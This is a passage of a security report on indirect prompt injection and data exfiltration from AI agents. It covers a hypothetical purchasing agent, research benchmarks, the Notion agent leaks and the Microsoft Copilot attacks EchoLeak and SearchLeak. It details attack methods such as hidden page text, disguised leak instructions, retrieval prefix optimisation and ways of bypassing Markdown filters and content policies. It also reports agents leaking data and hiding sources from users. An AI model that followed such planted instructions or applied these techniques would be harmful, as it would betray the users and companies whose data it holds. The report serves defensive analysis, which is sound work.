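# How retrieved third-party text can make an AI agent leak internal documents, and how to limit it

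## How outside text and internal documents end up in one agent's context

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools such as search, email or code. Most office work needs internal documents, so companies connect agents to them and let the same agents read web pages, incoming email, web forms and replies from other companies' software. All of this ends up in the agent's context, the combined text of instructions, documents and tool results that the model reads before producing its next output. Some of it is third-party text, which comes from people other than the user or the organisation running the agent. This text can contain instructions that the model sometimes follows, which can lead to exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider.

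In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in third-party text, and an agent reads them during a legitimate task and follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and the name. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the chatbot. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves material, an attacker needs no access to the chat, only to something the model is likely to fetch. They tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. Greshake and colleagues also described an assistant that can read and send email and has access to personal data, and warned that a planted message could extract data from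 it with no human involved. By 2025, researchers had done this to a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in the case known as EchoLeak.

It is harder to say how often this happens outside research. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the main security risks in software, ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because attackers have not tried very often.

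### A purchasing agent and one bad page

Suppose a manufacturer keeps an internal file of forty suppliers. Each row holds a supplier's name and website, the last price paid, and a budget ceiling (the most the company is willing to pay this year). A buyer asks the company's AI purchasing agent to add delivery times and certifications from the suppliers' websites and email a summary to a colleague in finance.

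The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it opens files and web pages in response. The software first assembles a context from the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the buyer's request. The model's first output is a tool call, a short structured request for the supplier file. The software opens the file, appends its contents to the context, including the budget ceilings, and runs the model again. The model then outputs a request for the first supplier's website, and the software downloads the page and appends that too. By the tenth supplier, the context holds the whole internal file followed by the text of ten outside websites, and any of it can influence what the model does next.

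The eleventh supplier's page contains a paragraph hidden from visitors by the page's styling. The agent's download tool collects the page's underlying code, so the paragraph enters the context along with the delivery times. It is written like an afterthought from the buyer, and it tells the agent to check the records before going on by opening a certain address on the supplier's site with the budget figures added to the end. If the model follows it, its next output is a web request much like the ten before it but with a longer address, and the software sends it. Web servers routinely log the addresses that visitors request, so the supplier now has the budget ceilings and can quote just below the one set for it. The agent moves on to the twelfth supplier, fills in the rest of the table and emails the colleague a good summary.

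The web request served here as an exit route, a channel through which data can leave. The agent has several others. It could add an outside recipient to the summary email, save a copy of the file in a folder that outsiders can open, or put an image in the summary and write the figures into the image's address. When the colleague opens the message, the mail program may fetch the image automatically, which sends the figures to whoever runs the image server. A domain-name lookup, the query a computer makes to find out where a website is, can also leak data, because an attacker who runs the name server for a domain can read whatever name the computer looks up. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, adds updating customer records and generating images or videos. In each case the stolen data travels inside the inputs of a tool call that looks legitimate.

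Two common controls restrict where an agent can send data. One is an allow-list, a fixed list of destinations that software may contact, with all others blocked. If the purchasing agent could reach only the forty suppliers' domains, an instruction to send the figures to an unknown server would fail. But the list has to include the eleventh supplier's domain, since the agent's task is to read it, and in this example the domain's owner is the thief. An honest supplier's site can also host an injection. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *IPI-proxy*, a tool for testing browsing agents, observe that any wiki page, comment field or third-party widget on an approved domain could carry an injection if an attacker can write to it. In that case the allow-list may still keep the data from the attacker, provided the attacker cannot read what the agent sends to the approved site.

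A web page's Content Security Policy lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other content. If the buyer reads the agent's answers in a browser window, a strict policy on that page stops an image address from carrying data to an unlisted domain. It has no effect on requests that the agent's own software sends from a server, or on images that a separate mail program loads. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, the text of the web standard, states that the policy reduces the harm from a malicious injection but does not replace careful checking of input and output, even for the older attacks it was designed to counter.

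### What "context poisoning" covers

Security organisations also use the term "context poisoning", usually in a narrower sense than the one used here. OWASP's December 2025 list of ten risks for agents includes "Memory and Context Poisoning". In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry emphasises persistence, meaning that the agent reads something hostile once and carries it into later work. The article's example is a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After a developer copied a code project and approved the installation of the packages it needed, planted instructions reached the agent's memory and global settings. There they could shape its behaviour in other projects and even after a reboot. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt, which holds the operator's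 standing instructions to the model.

MITRE also defines context poisoning by lasting change, and distinguishes poisoned memory from a poisoned thread, where a hostile message keeps affecting the agent for the rest of a conversation. The purchasing agent is a borderline case, because the hidden paragraph stays in the context until the job is done but leaves nothing behind. Other MITRE headings fit better. Content fetched directly from an attacker's own website can count as "drive-by compromise", while instructions planted in a source that the company controls, trusts or has connected to the agent, such as a document store, count as "tool data poisoning". The nearest entry on OWASP's list is "Agent Goal Hijack", and Chen and colleagues note that OWASP names indirect prompt injection there as a recurring path of attack.

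In this report, context poisoning means any third-party text that enters an agent's context and redirects its work, whether for a single step or for months. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers partly by how long an attack takes to become apparent, and found no benchmark that tested attacks persisting from one session to another. Benchmark success rates therefore describe attacks within a single session, like the one on the purchasing agent, and are a poor guide to poisoned memory.

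### Why the model follows the page

A language model reads its context as one stream of tokens, or word fragments. The buyer's request, the supplier file and the eleventh website come from different sources but reach the model in the same form. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the problem as everything getting "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Unlike a database program, which can keep a command separate from its data, the model has no partition between the two. To be useful, it must follow instructions written in ordinary language, wherever they appear in the stream.

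Developers try to separate text from different sources with role tags, special markers that label each stretch of text as coming from the operator, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. They then train the model to give some sources priority over others. For example, a supplier's web page arrives under a tool tag, and the model is supposed to use it as information without following any instructions in it.

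Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well that boundary holds. They asked an agent to summarise 100 Wikipedia pages. The agent could run commands on a computer that also held a file of secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Each page came in two versions. One hid a fake user command to find the file and upload it to an outside server. The other added a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the upload was allowed. In the published transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

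The OpenAI models in the test followed the plain fake command in 0 to 2% of runs, except for the small open model gpt-oss-20b, which followed it in 26%. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56 and 70%. These figures count every run in which the agent tried to upload the file, whether or not the upload went through. In a related experiment with harmful chat requests, success depended heavily on style. When Ye and colleagues had the forged reasoning rewritten in ordinary prose, with the argument unchanged, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

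Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the model infers who is speaking from how the text sounds, and that the tag has little effect when the two conflict. To test this in four models, they wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was present. Since the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then put real user messages under tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would also appear. The probes still classified the messages as user text, with average probabilities of 76 to 88%, and never gave the tool role more than 20%.

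A follow-up came closer to the purchasing agent's situation. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for one fixed command to send a file out, some of which stated that the text came from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts with the framed command embedded in web pages. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text on the probes, and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

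This is good evidence that the cause is more specific than general gullibility. However, the 1,000 attempts show a correlation across wordings, and a wording that sounds like a user might also be persuasive for some other reason, although Ye and colleagues did find that the pattern held among the framings that claimed to be from the user. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal account is untested on larger ones. The OpenAI models in the Wikipedia test date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to spot forged reasoning, but they doubt that this would fix the underlying confusion. In their view, a model that resists an injection has usually recognised a familiar attack rather than worked out where the text came from.

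If that is right, the rates of 0 to 2% may understate the risk to the buyer's company. An instruction to upload a file of passwords is a very familiar kind of attack, whereas a request to confirm supplier records at a supplier's address looks more like purchasing work. Even a small rate adds up over repeated runs. If the agent refreshes the file every week and follows the hidden paragraph 2% of the time, and the weekly runs are independent, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.98<sup>52</sup>, or about 65%. Real runs on the same page will not be fully independent, but an attacker can reword the page between them. OWASP, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and restricting what the model may do and where its outputs may go.

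### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison, an agent is at risk of leaking data if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which he calls the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction in the injected text.

The purchasing agent has all three. The private data is the supplier file, especially its column of budget ceilings. The untrusted content is the suppliers' websites. The email tool is the obvious means of outward communication, but the download tool is another, because every time the agent reads a page, it sends out an address that the model composed. Letting the agent email only colleagues would therefore still leave it a way to send data out. Unrestricted browsing gives any agent two parts of the trifecta, and access to a confidential file adds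 the third.

The agent has to read the websites to do this task, but the company could restrict its requests or its access to private data. Letting the agent open only the exact addresses already in the file, with nothing added to them, would stop the theft described above. However, the agent then couldn't follow a link to a supplier's delivery page. The easiest change is to give the agent a copy of the file without the budget ceilings, which it doesn't need to look up delivery times, and merge the results afterwards with ordinary software. Several published workflow designs use a similar separation. This is harder when the buyer wants the agent to compare the prices on the websites with the ceilings, because the agent then needs both.

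Users often assemble the full combination without intending to. Willison points to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into AI applications, which encourages users to mix tools from different makers. One connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, had all three parts by itself. It could read public messages that anyone might have written, open private code, and publish proposed changes where an outsider could see them. When researchers report a leak in a finished product, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the route the data took out, but no vendor can do that for the whole of an agent that a user has assembled from separate tools.

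## A test agent that searched the web and leaked a company secret

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent much like the purchasing agent and measured how often it leaked data. One of its two tools searched the internal knowledge base of a fictional company, which held a secret code for "Project Alpha". The other fetched text from web pages. To play the attacker, the researchers set up a blog post based on Wikipedia's article about artificial intelligence and a server that logged every request it received.

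In each attempt, a user asked the agent to summarise the blog post. The post also contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the Project Alpha code, write it into a web address on the attacker's server and open that address. An agent that complied used the same tool to read the page and to send the secret out. Each version of the instructions had its own number in the address, so the attacker could tell from the server's log which versions had worked.

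This agent had to fetch the secret before it could leak it, whereas the purchasing agent already had the confidential file in its context when it reached the bad page. Summarising a blog post didn't require that lookup, so a careful model had two chances to notice something odd, the lookup itself and the strange address.

### Results for 28 models

The researchers used 89 attack templates, which present the instructions in different ways. Each template came in its original form and 11 altered forms, giving 89 × 12 = 1,068 attempts per model. A language model produced five of the altered forms by lengthening, shortening, rephrasing or imitating the text, or by translating it into Hindi. The other six were made mechanically, by encoding the text in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) or in binary, inserting invisible characters, replacing words with emoji, randomising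 capitalisation, or adding control codes meant for a text terminal.

Grok 4, from xAI, leaked the code in 72.4% of attempts, Inception's Mercury in 29.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B in 28.3%. These were the three highest rates, and 15 of the 28 models leaked in fewer than 2% of attempts. Six scored 0.0%, among them OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 nano and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A single leak in 1,068 attempts would have rounded to 0.1%, so these six never leaked. All 28 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is too old to be a good basis for choosing a model today.

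Altering the text mostly made the attack less successful. Across all models, the original templates and the versions with terminal codes each succeeded more than 12% of the time, and success fell as the text moved further from the original. The binary version never worked. Base64 also failed, even on small models, which Rall and colleagues take as a sign that models now detect it, but the results would look the same if the models had failed to decode the string. Attackers alter text this way to get past filters that look for known phrases. This test had no filters, so it could not measure how much the alterations help with that.

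The average also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose which text to use. A score of 5% means that about 53 of the 1,068 texts worked, and an attacker who can test them privately on the same model will publish one of those. The best templates, in their original form, worked on nearly a third of the models, and several of them had been public since 2023. However, the researchers ran each text only once per model. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so the same text may give a different result on another try.

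Rall and colleagues found no clear link between leaks and model size, measured in parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Hermes 4, from Nous Research, leaked in 6.0% of attempts at 70 billion parameters and 0.1% at about 405 billion, while Qwen3 leaked in 8.2% at 33 billion and 28.3% at 235 billion. Models from the same company tended to leak at similar rates. The researchers attribute this to training, in particular OpenAI's practice of teaching models to rank the operator's instructions above anything that arrives through a tool. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the companies' models differ in many other ways.

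Later studies with more varied attacks found similar results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants successfully attacked all 13 models, and robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark run on 19 models, also showed that greater capability alone did not make a model robust.

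The Rall test favoured the attacker in two ways. The model had unrestricted internet access, whereas several commercial products now restrict the addresses an agent may open. The researchers also sent the agent straight to the malicious page. They acknowledge that a real attacker would first have to get the page to the top of the search results.

### Would the agent find such a page?

Many agents search documents with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The search software computes a vector for the user's question and compares it with the vector of every stored document, usually by taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is close to 1 for a good match. It then passes the few best matches to the agent.

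Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether an attacker's text can rank highly in that comparison. They used 11 standard collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each. For every question, they added one malicious text to the collection. Without further preparation, that text never appeared among the top five results.

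That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the malicious text, an instruction to ignore all other sources and answer "Yes", was unrelated to the questions. A fake supplier directory with a hidden paragraph would be relevant to a question about suppliers.

Chang and colleagues then put a short string of tokens in front of the malicious text, chosen to make the whole look as similar as possible to the question. If E is the embedding model, q the question and d the malicious text, they wanted the prefix x that maximises

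f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x + d)),

where x + d means the prefix followed by the text. There are far too many possible prefixes to try them all, so the researchers used the cross-entropy method, an established way of searching by repeated sampling:

1. Draw 5,000 random prefixes, usually of ten tokens each.
2. Score each one with the embedding model and keep the best fifth.
3. Count how often each token appears at each position among the best ones, and make those tokens more likely in the next draw. A token's new probability is 45% of its old one plus 55% of its share among the best prefixes.
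4. Repeat for 30 rounds and use the highest-scoring prefix.

This takes at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's model. The attacker doesn't need to see the model's internal workings or the other documents in the collection.

On seven of the 11 collections, prefixes of five to ten tokens put the malicious text in the top five results almost every time. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens to reach success rates that were mostly above 80%. The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack was harder where several existing documents closely matched the question, because the malicious text had to outrank them. On a collection of financial questions, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time with all eight embedding models the researchers tried.

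Chang and colleagues tested whether retrieval leads to a leak by giving agents the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. They wrote ten ordinary questions about the mailbox and planted one malicious email for each. One version of the email was designed to make the agent run a program that sent out the user's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to remote servers. In a team of GPT-4o agents, where one searched the mailbox and others handled files or ran code, the most effective version of the attack stole the keys in 80% of runs. A single GPT-4o agent ran the program in only 2 to 4%.

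Chang and colleagues suggest that the code-running agent received the program from a trusted teammate and never saw the email behind it. But they also rewrote the malicious text for the team, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using several agents. The optimised prefix mattered less here than you might expect from the cost figures. In the key-stealing tests, copying the user's question onto the front of the malicious email also put it in the top five every time, although the keys then left the team in only 56% of runs.

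The attacker still has to guess the question and, for an optimised prefix, the embedding model. A prefix built for a small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. The exact wording of the question matters less, since rephrasing it lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections.

Chang and colleagues tested only searches based on embeddings. Many real systems also match keywords, or use a second model to re-sort the first results. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), adding keyword matching stopped all 50 attacks optimised for embeddings alone, but all 25 attacks optimised for both kinds of search got through. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks through a complete product search with re-sorting. The attacks aimed to get a product recommended, so they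 are only indirect evidence about leaks. Strings of tokens optimised with full access to the model succeeded in under 2% of cases, while persuasive text written by a language model mostly survived.

Ordinary search spam can get a planted page into an agent's search results. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested pages that used tricks such as repeating the query in the title or copying most of a relevant article. These pages reached the top ten in 84.5 to 94.1% of cases, depending on the search method. A filter that scored each page for relevance, signs of spam and likely instructions reduced this to about 14 to 16%. However, the collection held only 5,183 scientific abstracts, so the pages faced far less competition than they would on the web, and the attackers did not adapt to the filter. In a follow-up with two small language models, the researchers could not confirm any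 case of a model carrying out the planted instruction, even without the filter.

On the open web, an attacker can also add text to a page that search engines already rank highly, which avoids having to get a new page ranked. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that write research reports from many sources and often return to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. A single altered page, sometimes with as few as 13 added words, reached the agent in 57 to 76% of runs on a topic. The attack promoted products and other names, and did not try to steal data.

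So the shortcut in the Rall test exaggerates the risk less than it might seem to. An attacker who can guess what a company's agent will search for has several ways to get the agent to read a page, though none is certain to work. The dishonest supplier in the purchasing example doesn't need them, because its site is on the agent's list.

### Why a score of zero can mislead

In the Rall test, the basic instructions openly asked the model for a secret code and a request that would send it out. A model could score zero because it resists instructions from web pages in general, or because it recognises this kind of request. Rahman and Kim (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *The Framing Gap* by keeping the leak the same and changing how the page described it.

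Their agent held a made-up access token and had instructions to send it only to one trusted server. It read a web page for an ordinary task, such as writing a summary, and then made one choice, either to send data to an address or to finish with a reply. The tools only recorded what the model tried to do, so nothing left the computer. The researchers paired each malicious page with a clean one and counted an attack as successful only when the agent kept the token after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the malicious one. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four small open models from different companies.

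The first set of pages used ten familiar kinds of attack, including direct commands, hidden text, encoded text and urgent messages supposedly from an IT audit. GPT-4o leaked in none of 200 trials. The second set presented the same leak as routine procedure. One page described the token as a checksum, a short code for checking that data arrived intact. Another described it as an ordinary configuration value, and others made the attacker's server look like part of the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked in every trial with the checksum and configuration pages. Across all eight pages in the set, including a baseline without any disguise, it leaked in an average of 40.0% of trials. Four of the other five models also leaked far more often on the second set. The exception was a small Mistral model, which had already leaked in 26% of trials on the first.

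These percentages depend heavily on the page's exact wording. When Rahman and Kim rewrote the checksum page in five ways, GPT-4o's leak rate ranged from 0 to 100% and averaged 52%. They calculate that an attacker who picks three of those wordings at random has about a 96% chance of at least one working. Thirteen newly invented disguises failed in all 130 trials, and naming the token as a credential, such as a key or password, seemed to make the model more cautious. However, some of the same ideas worked up to 60% of the time when the researchers inserted them into a page that was already effective. A working page is therefore valuable because other attackers can copy and adapt it.

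The order to keep the token confidential made little difference. Without it, GPT-4o still never leaked the token in trials with the openly worded pages, and its leak rate with the disguised pages rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%. (The 31.9% is from a second run of the test. The first gave 40.0%, which shows how much these figures vary.) Rahman and Kim conclude that the model had taken the page's text as part of its task, rather than weighing the order and deciding to break it. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking partly by how the text sounds.

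*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) gives some independent support. Its agents often complied when the user had asked for a financial report and the injection asked them to forward the same data, but they never complied when the user wanted a thank-you email and the injection asked for a hidden extra recipient. The paper has only one example of each kind, so other differences between the tasks could explain part of the gap.

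These results don't prove that GPT-5 nano or Claude Sonnet 4 would have leaked in the Rall test under a better disguise. Rahman and Kim tested neither model, and the models they did test are also old. But GPT-4o's 0% looked equally good, and it didn't predict how the model would handle the checksum page. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b leaked in 1.0% of Rall and colleagues' attempts but followed 26% of the plain fake commands in Ye and colleagues' test.

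Rahman and Kim also tried several defences against the disguised pages:

| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order not to send the token "in any form", with examples | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% |
| The same examples without "in any form" | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| Filter that looks for the token in outgoing data | GPT-4o | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Separate input channel for web text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
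| SecAlign, a training method against injections | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| One model role reads the page, another chooses the action | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Allow-list of destinations | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |

Leaks still occurred with SecAlign and with the separate channel, but the differences among the non-zero rates are too small to show that either defense made leaks more likely. In the filter's test, most pages asked for the token in a scrambled form, such as reversed, which a search for the exact token misses. An improved filter that undid those scramblings blocked all the leaks that used them but missed every leak that used ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places.

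The two zeros at the bottom follow from the design, because the attacker's server was not on the allow-list and the part of the split agent that reads the page never holds the token. The split agent still gave a usable summary in nine of ten runs, but summarising one page is an easy case because the agent does not have to change its plan in response to what it reads.

A separate model that only looked for instructions to disclose or transmit a secret flagged all 80 disguised pages and no clean ones. Rahman and Kim treat this as an upper limit on detection because they had told the model exactly what to look for. An attacker who adapts to a detector can evade it more often, but they did not test that.

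Finally, the researchers tried four of their pages on ChatGPT, using their own account. It leaked in none of 48 trials, although GPT-4o had leaked every time with two of the same disguises when they used it directly. ChatGPT may have used a different model, a filter or stricter instructions, but the researchers could not tell which. They also looked for the token only in ChatGPT's replies and connected no outside tools, so the results are weak evidence about a ChatGPT agent that can send email.

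### The same leak in Notion's agents

Claude Sonnet 4 was among the models that never leaked in Rall and colleagues' test. In September 2025, the security firm CodeIntegrity made a Notion agent running on the same model leak a client list. Companies use Notion's software for shared documents and databases. Notion had just released version 3.0, with agents that could work through tasks on their own and search the web.

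The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes a demonstration in which CodeIntegrity hid instructions in a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report. When a user uploaded the file and asked the agent to summarise it, the agent collected client data, put it into a web address and passed that address to its search tool, which sent the data to CodeIntegrity's server. Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, quotes the hidden text, in which CodeIntegrity asked for each client's name and annual revenue and described its server as an internal system of the user's company.

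The disguise resembles the look-alike servers in Rahman and Kim's test. The data left by the same route as in the Rall test, since Notion's search tool also accepted web addresses as queries. CodeIntegrity staged the attack with its own data and server, and the accounts give no success rate, so the case shows that the leak was possible but not how reliably the attack worked.

In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, Schneier wrote that no existing agent was secure against such attacks. But an agent using the same model without web access could not have sent the search.

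Notion responded within days. The Decoder reports that the company improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attached files, and began asking users to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opened them. Administrators could set rules for such links or switch off the agents' web access. According to Notion's *Custom Agents security features*, an agent now pauses for confirmation whenever it generates an address that was not in the user's original request. In the demonstration, this would have let the user stop the leak, but only if they noticed the client data in the address.

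Notion also tells customers that no system offers perfect protection. It recommends larger models for sensitive work because smaller ones tend to be easier to manipulate. The evidence for that advice is mixed. GPT-4o leaked less than GPT-4o mini in both of Rahman and Kim's sets, but in the Rall test the larger Qwen3 model leaked more than three times as often as the smaller one.

A few months later, another security firm found a way around the approval step. PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, published in January 2026, describes a user who uploads a job applicant's CV and asks Notion's assistant to update a hiring tracker. Hidden text in the CV makes the assistant add an image to the tracker, with the tracker's contents in the image's address. Notion asks the user whether to trust the outside site, but only after it has saved the edit and the user's browser has requested the image. That request has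 already sent out salary expectations and comments on candidates, so refusing permission doesn't prevent the leak.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for software makers. HackerOne's staff closed the report as "Not Applicable" before it reached Notion's team. After PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January, Notion contacted the firm and fixed the flaw that night.

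## Microsoft 365 Copilot: emails that made the assistant leak, 2025 to 2026

In both Notion attacks, the victim had to upload the attacker's file. Attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, could start with an email instead, because Copilot searches the user's mailbox and almost anyone can send email to it. Security researchers demonstrated such attacks in June 2025 and again in December 2026. They call them zero-click because the victim only has to use the assistant as usual and doesn't need to open the email.

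When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their email, Teams chats, and files on OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's services for storing and sharing documents, for relevant material. It can find anything the employee has permission to read, and the results go into its context together with the question.

### EchoLeak: how an unread email got data out

Aim Labs, the research team at the security firm Aim Security, found the first of these attacks in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the team's own account, explains how the attack got past each of Microsoft's defences.

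Copilot's search first had to retrieve the email, and the attacker could not know what the employee would ask. If Copilot searches by comparing vectors, as many search systems do, a short email on one subject will match only a narrow range of questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a very long email, expecting the software to split it into chunks and compute a vector for each one. Every section began with a heading on a different everyday subject, such as onboarding, common HR questions or leave of absence, and then repeated the same instructions. An employee who asked about taking leave could get both the company's leave policy and the attacker's email in the results.

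Aim Labs had also considered matching more questions by using many copies of a text, each slightly altered but still readable to a language model. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, adding or swapping a few characters lowered the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7. That was below the model's score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, and the plain headings were enough to get the email retrieved for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no figures for how often the headings worked.

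The first defence was a set of classifiers, models that screen incoming text for injections before Copilot's main model reads it. Microsoft calls them XPIA classifiers, after "cross-prompt injection attack", its term for indirect prompt injection. Aim Labs got past them by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Office email is full of requests from one person to another, so a classifier that blocked all such requests would block much ordinary mail. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train such classifiers on.

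The attacker instructed Copilot to write the most sensitive information in its context into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot could not send emails on its own at the time (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), so the data had to leave through the answer that Copilot showed to the employee.

The second defence, link removal, should have helped here. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window turns into formatted text, and Microsoft's software deleted links to outside sites before displaying an answer. However, it recognised only links written the usual way, with the address directly after the link's text. Markdown also allows a short label after the text, with the address given on a separate line. The software left these links in place, so an employee who clicked on one would have sent the data to the attacker.

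Aim Labs used an image so that the attack needed no click, since a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer. Copilot's software also removed outside images, but this third defence had the same gap as the link removal, because Markdown lets an image's address go on a separate line.

The fourth defence was the Content Security Policy on Copilot's page. It allowed images from only about 30 domains, most of them run by Microsoft, so the browser would not contact the attacker's server. Aim Labs looked for an allowed domain that would forward the request to that server. SharePoint had a function that fetched content from outside addresses, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A similar function in Teams needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, the Teams server opened the attacker's address with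 the data in it, and the attacker could read the data in their own server's log.

The browser had contacted only an approved domain, as the policy required. An allow-list like this protects data only if no approved server will forward a request to an address someone else chose. That is hard to guarantee for a list that includes all of SharePoint, Teams and Bing.

Copilot also normally cites its sources, which could have led the employee to the strange email. But the email asked its recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the citations. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

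Accounts of the attack differ on how much it could steal. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files. Ravia claims only that the attack could take anything already in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the documents retrieved for the question, and details such as the user's and company's names. If Ravia is right, the attacker depended partly on luck. A question about annual leave might retrieve only the leave policy, but the attack could also take confidential information from earlier in the same chat.

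Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft made the first repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix in May, all on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, and Aim Labs released its findings the same day. Microsoft said in the advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Any stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's servers, so the company was probably better able than its customers to check for such attacks.

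Aim Security sold protection for AI systems, and Ravia's post ends by recommending the firm's product without giving any test results for it. Microsoft's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but the claim that it was the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application is less well supported. Zenity Labs, another security firm's research team, argued in *EchoLeak: A Reminder That AI Agent Risks Are Here to Stay* that this attack path had been public for almost a year and that the same techniques still worked.

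Ravia describes EchoLeak as an "LLM scope violation", a narrower category than indirect prompt injection, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia hopes the narrower category will lead to better defences, as happened with stack overflows, a kind of memory error that programmers learned to catch with a specific check. The principle is sensible but harder to apply to ordinary language. A customer who emails to ask for the latest price list is also requesting information from outside the email, and a sales team may well want Copilot to help reply.

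### SearchLeak and the conflicting severity scores

In June 2026, the security firm Varonis published another attack on Copilot, which it called SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). The instructions were in a link that the victim had to click, not in retrieved text, so this was not an indirect prompt injection. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* points out that the link led to a real Microsoft domain, so tools that look for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it.

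Opening the link made Copilot treat part of the web address as the user's own request and search for whatever the attacker wanted, such as the contents of emails. *SearchLeak*, the Varonis account (Taler, 2026), lists login codes, messages and meeting details among the data at risk. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* summarises the two steps by which the data left. First, a timing flaw let the browser act on Copilot's answer before Microsoft's software had finished cleaning it. The browser then sent a request to Bing, which the Content Security Policy allowed, and Bing's servers passed it on to the attacker, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

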